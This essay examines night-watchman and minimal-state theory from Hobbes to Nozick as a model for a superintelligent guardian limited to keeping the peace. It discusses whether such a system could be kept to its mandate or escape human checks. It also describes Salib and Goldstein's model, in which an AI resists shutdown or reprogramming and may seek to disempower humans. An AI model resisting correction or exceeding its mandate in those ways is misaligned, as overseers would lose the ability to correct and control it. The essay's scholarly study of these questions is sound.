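# Minimal-state political theory and the idea of a superintelligent guardian limited to keeping the peace

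## The minimal state and the question it raises for AI

A minimal state only protects people against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract. It runs police, courts and an army, and leaves schools, pensions, poor relief and nearly everything else to voluntary arrangement. It is often called the night-watchman state. The idea developed within classical liberalism, the doctrine of free markets and limited government, and its best-known modern defender is the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. In the last few years, some writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the idea to ask whether people should build an AI system more powerful than any government and limit it to this protective role.

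Modeling a superintelligent guardian on the minimal state raises the old questions in political philosophy of why anyone should hold the power to coerce everyone else, and what could stop the holder from using that power for purposes other than keeping the peace.

### Force, rights and life without a state

Modern definitions of the state usually start from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined the state by its means rather than its purposes, as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Other people and institutions may still use force, but only as far as the state permits. A householder who fights off a burglar, for example, relies on a law of self-defence that the state upholds.

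The definition does not fit every case neatly. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, noted that the United States is still a state even though the Mafia uses force inside it, and that merely claiming a monopoly would not make someone a state. He settled for the necessary condition that a would-be state must announce that, as far as it is able, it will punish everyone it discovers using force without its permission. People can also challenge the monopoly without using force, by setting themselves up as a rival authority on when force is proper.

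Weber's definition doesn't limit what the force is for. Welfare states and theocracies both have a monopoly on force. An argument that somebody should hold the monopoly therefore doesn't show that the holder should do little with it.

Philosophers examine what the monopoly is good for by imagining a state of nature, in which people live without any common authority able to enforce rules. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes expected this to be a war of all against all, while John Locke, later that century, expected something milder. In Locke's version, which Nozick adopts, a law of nature already forbids people to harm one another in life, health, liberty or possessions, and anyone may punish an offender. But people judge their own cases, so they overestimate the harm they have suffered and punish too hard. The other side treats the excess as a new wrong, and a feud begins that neither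 party can credibly end. Weak people also cannot enforce their rights against strong ones. Locke called these problems "inconveniences" and thought civil government was the proper remedy.

Nozick preferred Locke's mild version of the state of nature to Hobbes's grim one because anarchy in which most people behave decently is the best anarchy anyone could reasonably hope for. If a state would improve even on that, the case for a state does not depend on a low opinion of human beings.

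The rights that a minimal state enforces are mostly negative rights, meaning rights not to be treated in certain ways, such as being killed, robbed or defrauded. A positive right is a right to be provided with something, such as medical care. A contract can also oblige a person to deliver goods, but that obligation starts with the person's own promise. Nozick argued that because negative rights are so strong, the state may not force some citizens to aid others, or forbid people to do something on the grounds that it is bad for them. Many readers find both conclusions hard to accept.

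A minimal state owes protection to everyone in its territory. The libertarianism.org encyclopedia entry *Minimal State* gives Nozick's two criteria for a state: a monopoly or near-monopoly on legitimate force in a territory, and protective services for everyone who lives there. A security firm that guarded only its paying customers would fail the second criterion.

### Where the night watchman came from

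The image of the state as a night watchman began as mockery of liberals. In a lecture to workers in Berlin on 12 April 1862, the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle said that the bourgeoisie saw only one purpose in the state, which was to protect the individual's freedom and property. He called this a night watchman's idea of the state, because a watchman's whole function is to prevent robbery and burglary. One English translation renders the German *Nachtwächter* as "policeman". Lassalle did not use the compound "night-watchman state" in this passage, though later writers credited it to him.

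Lassalle's mockery rested on a serious objection. He granted that the watchman's state might be enough if everyone were equally strong, clever, educated and rich. Since people are not equal, he argued, a state that only stands guard lets the stronger, cleverer and richer exploit the rest. Even a perfectly alert and honest watchman would not stop this exploitation if it involved no burglary. Lassalle wanted the state to use its members' combined strength to bring each of them to a level of education and freedom that none could reach alone.

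Sixty-five years later, the liberal Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises accepted Lassalle's label and defended the state it described. In *Liberalism*, Mises (1927) wrote that Lassalle had meant to make limited government look ridiculous, and replied that a state that stands guard is no more ridiculous than one that prepares sauerkraut or manufactures trouser buttons. He thought the insult had worked only because Germans of Lassalle's day were still captivated by the philosopher Hegel, who had elevated the state almost to a god, so calling it a night watchman seemed blasphemous.

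By 1974 "night-watchman state" had lost its mocking tone, and Nozick used "the night-watchman state of classical liberal theory" as a neutral label, with "minimal state" as a synonym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* records that his book won a National Book Award in 1975, and it is the source that writers on AI now cite. An editor's note to the English text of Lassalle's lecture observes that the state of affairs he mocked has since become a desirable one.

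The name reached AI by at least two routes. The 2025 blog post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* takes it from Nozick, and notes that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar idea under nearly the same name in 2022. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a hypothetical night-watchman aboard every spacecraft that sets out to colonise another star.

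### Superintelligence and the guardian

A superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. A guardian is a superintelligence that has the power to enforce rules on everyone but may use it only to prevent certain wrongs. A system that only gives advice is not a guardian, because it cannot make anyone comply. A system that runs the economy or decides how people should live is not a guardian either, because its mandate goes beyond preventing those wrongs.

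People who want a guardian fear that powerful AI will let small groups commit mass murder or push rival governments into war, and they think a stronger, impartial system could prevent both. They want its mandate to be narrow so that humanity can survive these dangers without permanently settling its values or form of government while it still understands little about either.

Proposals for a superintelligent night watchman differ over which wrongs it should prevent, but all of them give it immense power and a narrow job. This combination makes the minimal state a natural model for such a system, but it is also a reason to check whether the model fits.

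### Three questions for any enforcer

Anyone who defends an enforcer, whether a government or a machine, has to explain why there should be one rather than several or none, why its task should be narrow, and what keeps it to that task.

Mises gives part of the answer to why there should be a single enforcer. He argued that a few people who will not keep the rules could make social life impossible for everybody else, so somebody must be able to compel them. He thought anarchism would work only among angels and saints. His argument shows that a society needs force, but not that a single body must hold it. Locke's account of feuds comes closer to showing that, since two enforcers who disagree about a case have nobody above them to settle it. Two superintelligences with conflicting instructions might be in the same position.

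Nozick saw that this kind of argument can mislead by comparing the worst imaginable state of nature with an ordinary, tolerable state. A cautious person should compare it with the worst possible state, "including future ones", and Nozick thought the state of nature would surely win that comparison. He did not believe that this or any other rule for choosing under uncertainty settled the matter. He also remarked that people who had given up the state could, it seems, always bring it back. Both points apply more strongly to a guardian, because one that went wrong is a strong candidate for the worst future state, and people who regretted installing it might have no way to remove it.

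Mises and Nozick both conclude that the state's task should be narrow, but for different reasons. Mises argued that private property is the best basis for social life, and that a government that takes on more and more economic activity ends by abolishing it. Nozick argued that a larger state violates people's rights, and would do so even if it made them better off. The difference hardly matters while governments are clumsy. It would matter a good deal if a superintelligence could manage an economy better than markets do, because that would weaken Mises's argument from good results but not Nozick's argument from rights. Supporters of a guardian mostly argue instead that the enforcer should not settle what a good long-run order looks like, because nobody yet knows.

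Elections, courts and constitutions help keep a state's enforcers to their task, and so does the rulers' dependence on their staff, which Weber described. Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and they keep them through pay, honour and a shared belief that the rulers are legitimate. Soldiers and clerks can still refuse. A guardian that operated its own machines might need no staff, and would then lack this informal check. A 2026 essay from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the question of what would keep such a guardian to its task as decisive. The essay leans against its own proposal unless there are strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code, and it does not trust any present-day government with the surveillance required.

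Four positions in political philosophy answer these questions differently. Hobbes argues that only a sovereign, a person or assembly with undivided power, can keep people out of the war of all against all, and that dividing or limiting this power risks a return to that war. Nozick tries to show that a minimal state, a single enforcer of rights, could arise without violating anyone's rights, and that it may then do nothing beyond protecting them. Anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard reject a monopoly on enforcement and expect several protective agencies, firms that enforce their clients' rights, to settle their disputes by agreement. Republican philosophers object to domination, which is exposure to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that power is ever used.

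### What the analogy has to carry over

Nozick's argument for the legitimacy of a night-watchman state extends to a night-watchman machine only if the machine meets the conditions he reasoned from. If it does not, someone could accept everything in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* and still deny that the book supports such a guardian.

One of those conditions is that rights take the form of what Nozick calls side constraints, which limit what an agent may do even to prevent a greater number of similar wrongs. In his example, a mob is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and punishing an innocent person might calm it and reduce the total number of rights violated. An official trying to minimise violations would have to punish that person, but an official bound by side constraints may not. Nozick called the goal of minimising violations a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it.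 If engineers trained a guardian to make violence as rare as possible, it would be the kind of enforcer he argued against, even if its list of forbidden wrongs matched the minimal state's exactly.

The minimal state's legitimacy also depends on where its authority comes from. Nozick held that what people may do to one another limits what they may do through a state or to set one up. If no individual has the right to search every laboratory on Earth, two governments do not acquire that right by signing a treaty and handing the work to a machine. How the enforcer comes to power matters too. Nozick contrasted his own account, in which a state arises by permissible steps, with a theory in which the state of nature decays into one, much as a body ages. He wrote that such a theory might resign people to the state but would not justify it. The same objection applies to the argument that some superintelligence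 will end up on top anyway, so it had better be a narrow one. That may be a good reason to prefer the narrow one, but it gives the guardian none of the legitimacy that Nozick claimed for the minimal state.

In Nozick's theory, rights belong to individuals, while the guardian proposed in the 2025 post would stop invasions, genocides and bioterrorism but leave single murders to national police. An argument about what each person may demand does not automatically apply to a body that deals mainly with governments.

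A machine guardian might also differ from a minimal state for the better, by meeting a condition that human enforcers never have. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* compared the proposal to the United States acting as world policeman while promising to respect other nations' sovereignty, and asked what a machine would add. It might make commitments more credible, judge disputes impartially, or enforce the rules without using its surveillance for other purposes. The commenter doubted the gain in credibility, since governments could already bind themselves very firmly if they knew what they wanted to commit to. The commenter was also doubtful about impartial judging, because powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial human judges when such judges were available. Impartial enforcement seemed the most promising, though the commenter guessed that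 human institutions could already have managed it and that something other than technology had prevented it.

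## Hobbes's case for a single undivided power

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after most of a decade of civil war in England. He argued that people can live in peace only under one power strong enough to frighten all of them, and that nobody can place enforceable limits on that power. An advocate of a superintelligent guardian with a narrow mandate would like to keep the argument for a single strong enforcer and drop the argument against limits, but Hobbes thought both followed from the same premises.

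In the book's *Introduction*, he also described the state as a kind of machine. He compared living bodies to watches, with a spring for a heart and wheels for joints, and called the state an "artificial man", bigger and stronger than a natural one, which people build for their own protection. Its officials are the joints, reward and punishment are the nerves, and sovereignty is the soul. The passage doesn't show that Hobbes foresaw AI. *Leviathan* mentions automata only once, as Ziyaad Bhorat points out in a paper on the subject, and Hobbes's artificial man consists of human beings and has no strength except theirs. Some of his reassurances about powerful rulers assume that rulers depend on the strength of their people, and a superintelligent guardian might not.

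### Why rough equals fight

Hobbes begins with equality in chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*. People differ in strength and cleverness, but not by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, and his evidence is that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom.

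Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both have, each has a realistic chance of taking it, so they become enemies. Someone who plants a field must expect others to band together and seize it, and those who seize it face the same danger from the next group.

This gives everyone a reason to strike first, which Hobbes called "anticipation". The most reasonable way to be safe is to master other people, by force or by trickery, until nobody else is strong enough to be a threat. This holds even if only a few people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, because those who would happily live within modest bounds cannot survive for long on defence alone while others grow stronger. They have to expand too. Hobbes added reputation as a third motive, alongside gain and safety. Without a common power, people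 will fight over a word, a smile or a different opinion.

Hobbes used "war" to mean a standing readiness to fight. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. People in a state of nature may therefore be at war on a day when nobody fights. They don't farm, build or trade much, because they can't count on keeping the results. Hobbes reminded readers who found this view of humanity insulting that they locked their doors at night, and locked their chests against their own servants and children, even though their country had laws and officers to enforce them.

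Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived in a state of nature, but he thought that rulers did, because they had no authority above them. They faced one another like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies. He conceded, however, that their standoff does not cause the misery that individuals suffer in a state of nature, because each ruler protects the industry of his subjects. If a standoff between a few armed states is bearable, anyone who proposes a guardian over governments needs a further reason to think it has become unbearable. Cheap weapons designed with AI might be such a reason, since they could let a small group destroy a state, much as Hobbes thought any man could kill another.

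### Promises without a sword

People in this condition have a reason to agree to stop fighting. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes explains why agreement alone fails. In the state of nature everyone has a right to anything they judge useful for staying alive, including other people's bodies. It is rational for them to give up this right if others will do the same. But whoever keeps the agreement first has no assurance that the other side will follow, and "does but betray himself to his enemy". Hobbes concludes that such an agreement is void on any reasonable suspicion, unless a common power can compel both sides to keep it.

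Hobbes argues in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, that alliances do not solve the problem either. When groups are small, a few extra fighters on one side can decide the outcome, which encourages attack. In a large group, people who each follow their own judgement get in one another's way. An alliance formed for a single war tends to break up once it has won. Hobbes granted that bees and ants live together without a government, but he thought this was possible only because what is good for each is good for all, and because none of them believes it could govern better.

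A two-player game models the problem in modern terms. A and B each decide whether to wait or attack. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by waiting. Attacking is better by 1 whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy, and B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1, although both would have got 3 if both had waited.

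Suppose an enforcer catches an attacker with probability *p* and imposes a penalty worth *F*. Attacking then yields 4 − *pF* on average against someone who waits and 1 − *pF* against another attacker. Waiting becomes the better choice in both cases once *pF* is greater than 1. An enforcer that catches half of all attackers needs a penalty above 2, and one that catches one in a hundred needs a penalty above 100. An enforcer that never misses can keep the peace with a penalty barely above 1. Hobbes expected the sovereign to rule by terror. A superintelligence that saw nearly everything could be much milder, but it would have to watch nearly everyone. No penalty deters attackers who don't care what happens to them or who expect to destroy the enforcer, so the enforcer would have to act before they attack.

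The enforcer may also take an amount *t* from each player, however they behave. This does not change anyone's reasons for waiting or attacking, and life under the enforcer is still better than mutual war if 3 − *t* is more than 1, which means *t* must be below 2. Hobbes's claim that even a harsh ruler is better than civil war amounts to a claim that *t* will stay below 2, but nothing in the game keeps it there.

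### A simulated state of nature

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) simulated Hobbes's story in *Artificial Leviathan*, an early experiment with language models. They put nine agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into a simple world. Each agent began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, ate 1 unit of food a day, and could farm, trade, rob or donate once a day. An agent facing a robber could resist or concede. If it conceded, it became the robber's subordinate, and the robber was then supposed to protect it from others.

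All four baseline runs ended with every agent under a single ruler. In the run that the researchers chart day by day, this happened on day 21. Across 85 runs with varied settings, robbery attempts fell from 39.1 per cent of actions before a single ruler emerged to 3.7 per cent afterwards. Robberies that met resistance fell from 31.2 to 1.0 per cent, while farming rose from 47.7 to 73.7 per cent. No agent ever donated anything. Agents with longer memories tended to reach a single ruler sooner, perhaps because they remembered how often they had lost.

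These numbers are weak evidence for Hobbes, because the researchers wrote much of his theory into the instructions. They told the agents they were self-centred, suspicious of strangers and free of ethical restraint, and that they should rob when they ran short of food. They told an agent facing a robber to give in only after losing to that robber many times. Conceding was permanent, and when a ruler conceded to a stronger agent, all its subordinates also came under the new ruler. Groups could therefore merge but never split, so a single ruler was close to the only possible outcome. Subordinates also had no right to resist their ruler, so the rules themselves explain some of the fall in resisted robbery.

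The researchers also kept the agents' strengths close together so that no agent would take over too early. Under their formula, an agent with a strength of 0.9 would beat one with 0.5 only about 60 per cent of the time. The simulation therefore has little bearing on a guardian far stronger than everyone else. Dai and colleagues claim only a "structurally Hobbesian dynamic". The study is best read as historical evidence that a language model of that period would act out a Hobbesian script.

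### What people give up and what they keep

In Hobbes's account, people leave the state of nature by all agreeing with one another. Each person gives the sovereign their right to govern themselves, on condition that all the others do the same. Every subject then counts as the author of whatever the sovereign does for the common peace.

In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argues that the sovereign cannot break the agreement that creates him, because the subjects make it with one another and he promises nothing. He could not have made a promise to the people as a whole, because before they had a sovereign they were not a single body that could receive one. Separate promises to individuals would be useless, because if a subject alleged a breach and the sovereign denied it, no judge could settle the matter and force would decide it. Hobbes also holds that because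 the subjects have authorised the sovereign's acts, he can behave wickedly towards them but cannot do them an injustice.

The agreement can even come from fear of the ruler. Hobbes writes in chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, that people who choose a sovereign do so because they fear one another, while conquered people submit because they fear the conqueror. He gives the sovereign the same rights in both cases. The conquered are bound by their own submission in return for life and bodily liberty, not by the victory alone, so a prisoner in chains owes nothing. By this standard, a guardian that nobody chose would become legitimate once people submitted to it in exchange for their lives. Nozick, who wanted a state to arise only by permissible steps, would not have accepted that, and few people today would call it consent.

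Subjects do keep some liberties, which Hobbes lists in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*. Nobody can give up the right to resist being killed, wounded or imprisoned, because people entered the agreement in order to stay alive. A condemned man may therefore fight his executioner, even though the sovereign has the right to execute him. A subject may refuse an order to kill himself, and need not confess to a crime without a promise of pardon. He may also sue the sovereign under existing law over a debt or a piece of land. But nobody may resist the sovereign to protect someone else, even an innocent person.

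For Hobbes, a subject's right to resist doesn't limit what the sovereign may do. A condemned man who resists and the sovereign who punishes him both act within their rights, and the stronger one prevails. The right to resist is worth something against a human ruler, because people can hide, escape or find allies, but it would be worth very little against a superintelligence.

Hobbes also holds that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. This rule could undo one of the main hopes for a guardian, that it would leave existing governments in charge of ordinary life. If the guardian could disarm any government at will, each government would protect its citizens only by the guardian's permission. Under Hobbes's rule, those citizens would then have a good argument that they owed their obedience to the guardian.

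### Why Hobbes thought a limited sovereign impossible

Hobbes's main argument against limiting the sovereign, in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, is that it leads to a regress. If the law binds the sovereign, somebody must be able to judge whether he has broken it and punish him if he has. Whoever can do this is the real sovereign. If the law binds this second sovereign too, there must be a third to punish him, and the regress ends only with someone whom nobody can judge.

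The argument applies to a guardian with a written mandate. If an international council can rule that the guardian has overstepped and shut it down, the council holds the supreme power, and people will want to know what limits the council. If the council can rule but cannot enforce its rulings, the guardian stays within its mandate only because it is disposed to.

Hobbes also thought that a ruler with a narrow purpose needs broad powers. His sovereign, like the guardian, has a single task, peace and defence. He held that whoever has a right to the end has a right to the means, and may judge what those means are. From this task he derived control of the army, the courts, taxation, appointments and the rules of property, and even the censorship of books, because he thought people's actions come from their opinions. He thought these powers could not be separated, because a ruler without an army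 cannot carry out the judgments of his courts, and a ruler without money cannot keep an army. A guardian whose only goal was to prevent mass violence could use the same reasoning to justify controlling laboratories, public debate and national budgets. Nozick's side constraints would block this reasoning, because they restrict the means whatever the end, but someone would still have to judge when a constraint applied.

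Hobbes saw dangers even in limits that a ruler accepts willingly. A king who settles for less power than peace requires will have to take the rest back in an emergency, which will look unjust and give people a reason to rebel. Hobbes also told how Athens made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. Solon had to pretend to be mad, and raise the subject in verse, before the city could deal with an enemy at its gates. Anyone drafting a permanent mandate for a guardian faces a similar difficulty. A rule without exceptions may some day forbid something necessary, but letting the guardian make exceptions whenever it sees a need would leave it under little restraint.

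The weak point in the regress is Hobbes's assumption that powers must be ranked, each one above the next. Each could instead be able to obstruct another, with none supreme. Hobbes rejected this arrangement because, he wrote, "powers divided mutually destroy each other", and he blamed the English civil war on the belief that power was divided between King, Lords and Commons. History since then has mostly gone against him. The United States has divided power among a president, Congress and the courts since 1789 and has had one civil war since. Hobbes anticipated such appeals to practice and argued that they prove nothing, since even if everyone in the world built houses on sand, it would not follow that they ought to. But the survival of a divided government for more than two centuries is some evidence that divided power can last.

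Branches of government can check one another in a circle when none can overpower all the others and each depends on officials and soldiers who may refuse to obey. A guardian stronger than everyone else combined could not be checked this way. Hobbes's regress is therefore a poor argument against constitutional government but a much better one against a limited superintelligence.

Engineers might hope to end the regress by building the limits into the guardian. Hobbes distinguished between something held back by an outside obstacle and something that stays still because of its own constitution, like a stone. He had no reason to apply the second idea to kings, but a machine might be unable or unwilling to exceed its mandate because of how it was made. It would then need no judge above it, provided that the mandate gave a clear answer in every case and nobody could alter the machine. Where the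 mandate was unclear, the guardian's own reading would be final, and anyone who could alter the machine would hold the power that Hobbes called sovereign.

### Where the equality premise holds

The best Hobbesian case for a superhuman enforcer starts from rivals armed with AI, since they may fit Hobbes's description of the state of nature better than the kings of his own day did. If a small group could make a pathogen that killed millions, the weak could kill the strong. A lead in AI might be decisive, which raises the value of striking first. The lead might also be hard for outsiders to measure, and Hobbes thought that in a state of nature people discover who is stronger only by fighting. Whichever country complied first with a treaty to disarm or slow down would be exposed if the others did not comply, which is Hobbes's problem of the first performer. No existing government could easily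 serve as the common power, since each is a party to the conflict. A superintelligence might be strong enough to enforce a settlement and perceptive enough to catch nearly every breach of it, and it need not have any national pride to defend.

The same premise fails between the guardian and everyone else, because no individual, and perhaps no alliance, would be a danger to it. Hobbes was willing to trust an unlimited ruler partly because rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, "in whose vigour consisteth their own strength and glory". A guardian that did not need human soldiers, workers or taxpayers would have no such reason to keep people strong. Hobbes also called the state a "mortal god" and expected every sovereignty to be vulnerable to foreign war and civil discord. Even a terrible state would therefore probably end, but a terrible guardian might not. Locke later replied that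 people would be foolish to escape the dangers they pose to one another by submitting to something far more dangerous.

Hobbes thought civil war was worse than anything a government could do to the people in general. That ranking is plausible for human rulers, who need living subjects. The Hobbesian case for building a guardian depends on the same ranking, but the ranking does not hold for a guardian whose failure could be as deadly as the war it was built to prevent.

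### Trade in place of a common power

Humans and AIs might also be in a state of nature with each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use that phrase for the default legal position. They model the conflict between humans and AIs that have different goals, can reason strategically and are at least moderately powerful.

Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has a reason to shut the first one down or reprogram it. The AI has a reason to resist, because either would stop it from achieving its goals, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to act quickly. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though both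 would be better off at peace. Threats of punishment do little to deter the AI, because it already expects its owners to switch it off.

Salib and Goldstein do not think a right not to be shut down would be enough either. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and any gain it gave one side would be a loss to the other. They propose instead letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Humans could then, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would leave both sides a little better off, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter them.

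In the game of waiting and attacking, trade makes peace more valuable. Suppose it raises each side's payoff when both wait from 3 to 5, while a lone attacker still gets 4. Waiting is then better against a side that waits. But attacking is still better against a side that attacks, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0, so each side does better by waiting only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one half. Trade can therefore remove the gain from attacking a peaceful side and still leave Hobbes's second motive, distrust.

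The proposal also needs somebody to enforce the contracts. Salib and Goldstein admit that courts could not enforce a single contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. They rely instead on ordinary bargains small enough for a court to handle. But the courts belong to human states, so one of the two sides would control the enforcement of every judgment. An AI would have to believe that human officials would take money from a human company and give it to a machine. It would have some reason to believe this, since courts already enforce the rights of unpopular foreign corporations. A court can also collect from an AI only while the state can overpower it.

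People who made a contract with a stronger AI would have to rely on the AI expecting to gain more from future trade than from taking what it wanted. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could remain the better option for a long time, because AI labour might become so valuable that AIs would gain by leaving less valuable work to humans. If trade stopped being the better option, the contract would again be only words. A guardian with power over both sides could enforce such contracts, but nobody could make the guardian keep its own.

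## Nozick's derivation of the minimal state

Hobbes's subjects create their ruler by all agreeing to have one. Nozick wanted to show that a state could arise without such an agreement. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he starts with people in Locke's milder state of nature, who defend themselves and buy protection. He argues that they would end up with a minimal state without violating anyone's rights.

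Nozick was answering the anarchists. He says a long conversation with one of them, Murray Rothbard, stimulated his interest in their views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anarchists like Rothbard hold that even a minimal state wrongs people by taxing them and by forcibly suppressing or controlling anyone who competes with it in providing protection. If that is true of every possible state, no state is legitimate, however little it does. To refute this, Nozick needed to show only that one possible state would commit neither wrong.

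### From neighbours to a dominant association

People who cannot defend themselves alone might band together and promise to come when any member calls. Nozick sees several problems with this. Everyone is always on call, a paranoid member can summon the whole group over nothing, and when two members quarrel, each calls on the others for help. A group that refused to take sides would tend to break up, and it would attract aggressors, who could join many groups to be safe from all of them. Groups that last will therefore adopt a procedure for finding out who is in the right and pay specialists to do the work. Protective agencies then start selling policies at different prices. They discourage private revenge by refusing to defend a client against the retaliation it provokes.

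Eventually a client of one agency accuses a client of another, and the agencies reach different verdicts. Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering. One agency may win every fight, in which case the loser's clients switch to it. Each agency may win near its own headquarters and lose further away, so that clients who live where the other agency is stronger either move or switch agencies. Or the agencies may be evenly matched and, to avoid constant, wasteful battles, agree to obey a common judge when their verdicts differ.

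If the agencies fight until one wins, only one remains in each area. Several survive if they accept a common judge, but Nozick counts them as parts of one federal system. He calls the agency or federation that prevails the dominant protective association. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023) adds that mergers between agencies also violate no rights, because people join the agencies voluntarily.

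Nozick thinks the market for protection, unlike most markets, would produce a monopoly without a government's help, because the value of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. A car still gets its owner to work when other people have better ones, but a protection agency loses when it fights a stronger rival. As clients leave the weaker agency, its service becomes worth less to those who remain, so more of them leave.

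The dominant association is not yet a state, because some people in its territory still enforce their own rights and it protects only those who pay. Nozick closes these gaps one at a time. The intermediate step is what he calls an ultraminimal state, which has a monopoly on all force except immediate self-defence but protects only people who buy its policies. A minimal state is equivalent to an ultraminimal state that also hands out tax-funded vouchers for protection. That looks like redistribution, and Nozick has to explain why a libertarian should accept it for police when he rejects it for schools.

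### Stopping the independents

Suppose that nearly everyone has joined the association, but a few independents have not. One of them believes that a client has robbed her and sets out to punish him. The association could ban independents from its clients' land, but this would leave gaps in its territory, and independents with helicopters could still reach its clients. It could also let her go ahead, check the facts afterwards and punish her if she was wrong, but by then she might have killed an innocent man.

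Nozick argues that the association may stop her beforehand if she decides guilt by an unreliable method, such as consulting tea leaves. She knows that punishing the man would violate his rights unless he is guilty, and she has not properly found out whether he is. She therefore acts wrongly even if he did rob her. Anyone may resist punishment by an unreliable or unfair procedure, or by one whose reliability nobody has shown him, and clients can authorise the association to resist for them. The association will publish a list of procedures it accepts and punish people who use unreliable ones on its clients.

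Nozick limits this power. The association may not treat a procedure as forbidden merely because it has not yet approved it. No individual has that right, since a criminal could then refuse to approve any procedure and punish whoever punished him. People must also tolerate procedures that are only slightly riskier than their own. Nozick gives no exact rule for how much extra risk is too much and admits that the natural-rights tradition offers little guidance.

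Everyone, independents included, has the same right to stop unreliable punishers. That right includes stopping people who exercise it wrongly, so once one association is much stronger than the rest, only that association can enforce its own judgement against everyone. Nozick calls this a *de facto* monopoly, a monopoly in fact rather than by right. This monopoly makes the dominant association an ultraminimal state.

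### What the association owes them

The ban leaves independents unable to deter clients who might wrong them, even though some independents would never have punished an innocent person. Nozick addresses this with the principle of compensation, under which people who forbid someone to do something that only might harm others must compensate that person for any disadvantage the ban causes.

Nozick illustrates the principle of compensation with an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, though he might have driven all his life without hurting anyone. In a society that depends on cars the ban is a serious handicap, so the people who gain safety from it should help to pay for his taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. They also owe nothing to a manufacturer who loses the use of a dangerous process but has other profitable ones, because he is no worse placed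 than people normally are. Nozick had no full theory of what counts as a disadvantage, and he wrote that he was "not completely comfortable" relying on a principle whose details were unsettled.

An obvious objection is that the association either has a right to forbid the risky activity and owes nothing, or has no such right and should stop forbidding it. Nozick replies that a right to forbid something may be conditional on compensating the people who are forbidden to do it.

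The cheapest way to compensate independents is usually to supply them with protection. Suppose the cheapest policy costs 30 a year and an independent would have spent 10 a year on enforcing her own rights. The ban saves her 10, so the association pays the other 20, and she gets protection for what self-help would have cost her.

This subtraction depends on two assumptions. The 10 has to be money. If she would have spent time and effort instead, the ban puts no cash in her pocket, and if she is poor the association must cover the full 30. She must also be unable to spare anything more, because Nozick compensates only people who would be disadvantaged by buying protection for themselves. The full rule is

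compensation = price of the cheapest policy − money she would have spent on self-help − any further money she can comfortably spare,

with nothing owed if the answer is zero or less.

| The independent | Money self-help would have cost | Further money she can spare | Association owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have spent money, has nothing to spare | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Would have spent money, has a little to spare | 10 | 5 | 15 |
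| Would have spent only time, has nothing to spare | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Comfortably off | 10 | 20 or more | 0 |

The association protects independents only against its paying clients, not against other independents, and it doesn't protect those who refuse to pay their share. Clients don't all resign in the hope of free protection because each resignation adds another person against whom that protection doesn't apply.

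Nozick concludes that the arrangement is not redistributive, because the clients are paying a debt rather than giving to the poor. The association has a de facto monopoly and protects outsiders against its clients, so he counts it as a minimal state.

The last step depends on the people who run an ultraminimal state fulfilling their moral duty to compensate independents, which they might not do. Nozick assumed that people generally do what they are morally required to do, and he conceded that his explanation would inspire more confidence if it also identified an incentive for them to do so. A guardian in the same position would need a built-in disposition to compensate independents, because they could not force it to.

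### A state that nobody planned

Nozick calls this an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith, because it shows how something that looks designed could come about without anyone intending it. His example is money. In a barter economy, people accept goods that they expect to pass on easily. The more people accept a particular good, the more useful it becomes to accept it, until everyone uses it as money although nobody proposed this. In the same way, nobody in Nozick's account is trying to found a state. People buy protection to be safe, agencies accept a common judge to avoid fighting, and the association stops dangerous punishers to protect its clients.

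Nozick's derivation does not need a social contract, which he thought would be hard to get. An agreement that needs nearly everyone will usually work without any particular person, so each person does better by staying out while the others bind themselves. He also declined to call the process he describes a social contract, because a definition loose enough to include it would also include the pattern of who sits where in a city's cinemas on a given evening.

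If the state's authority came from a contract, someone who never signed could object that it did not bind her. Nozick's association doesn't rely on her agreement. It claims only to defend its clients against her, as they could have defended themselves, and to compensate her for the resulting disadvantage.

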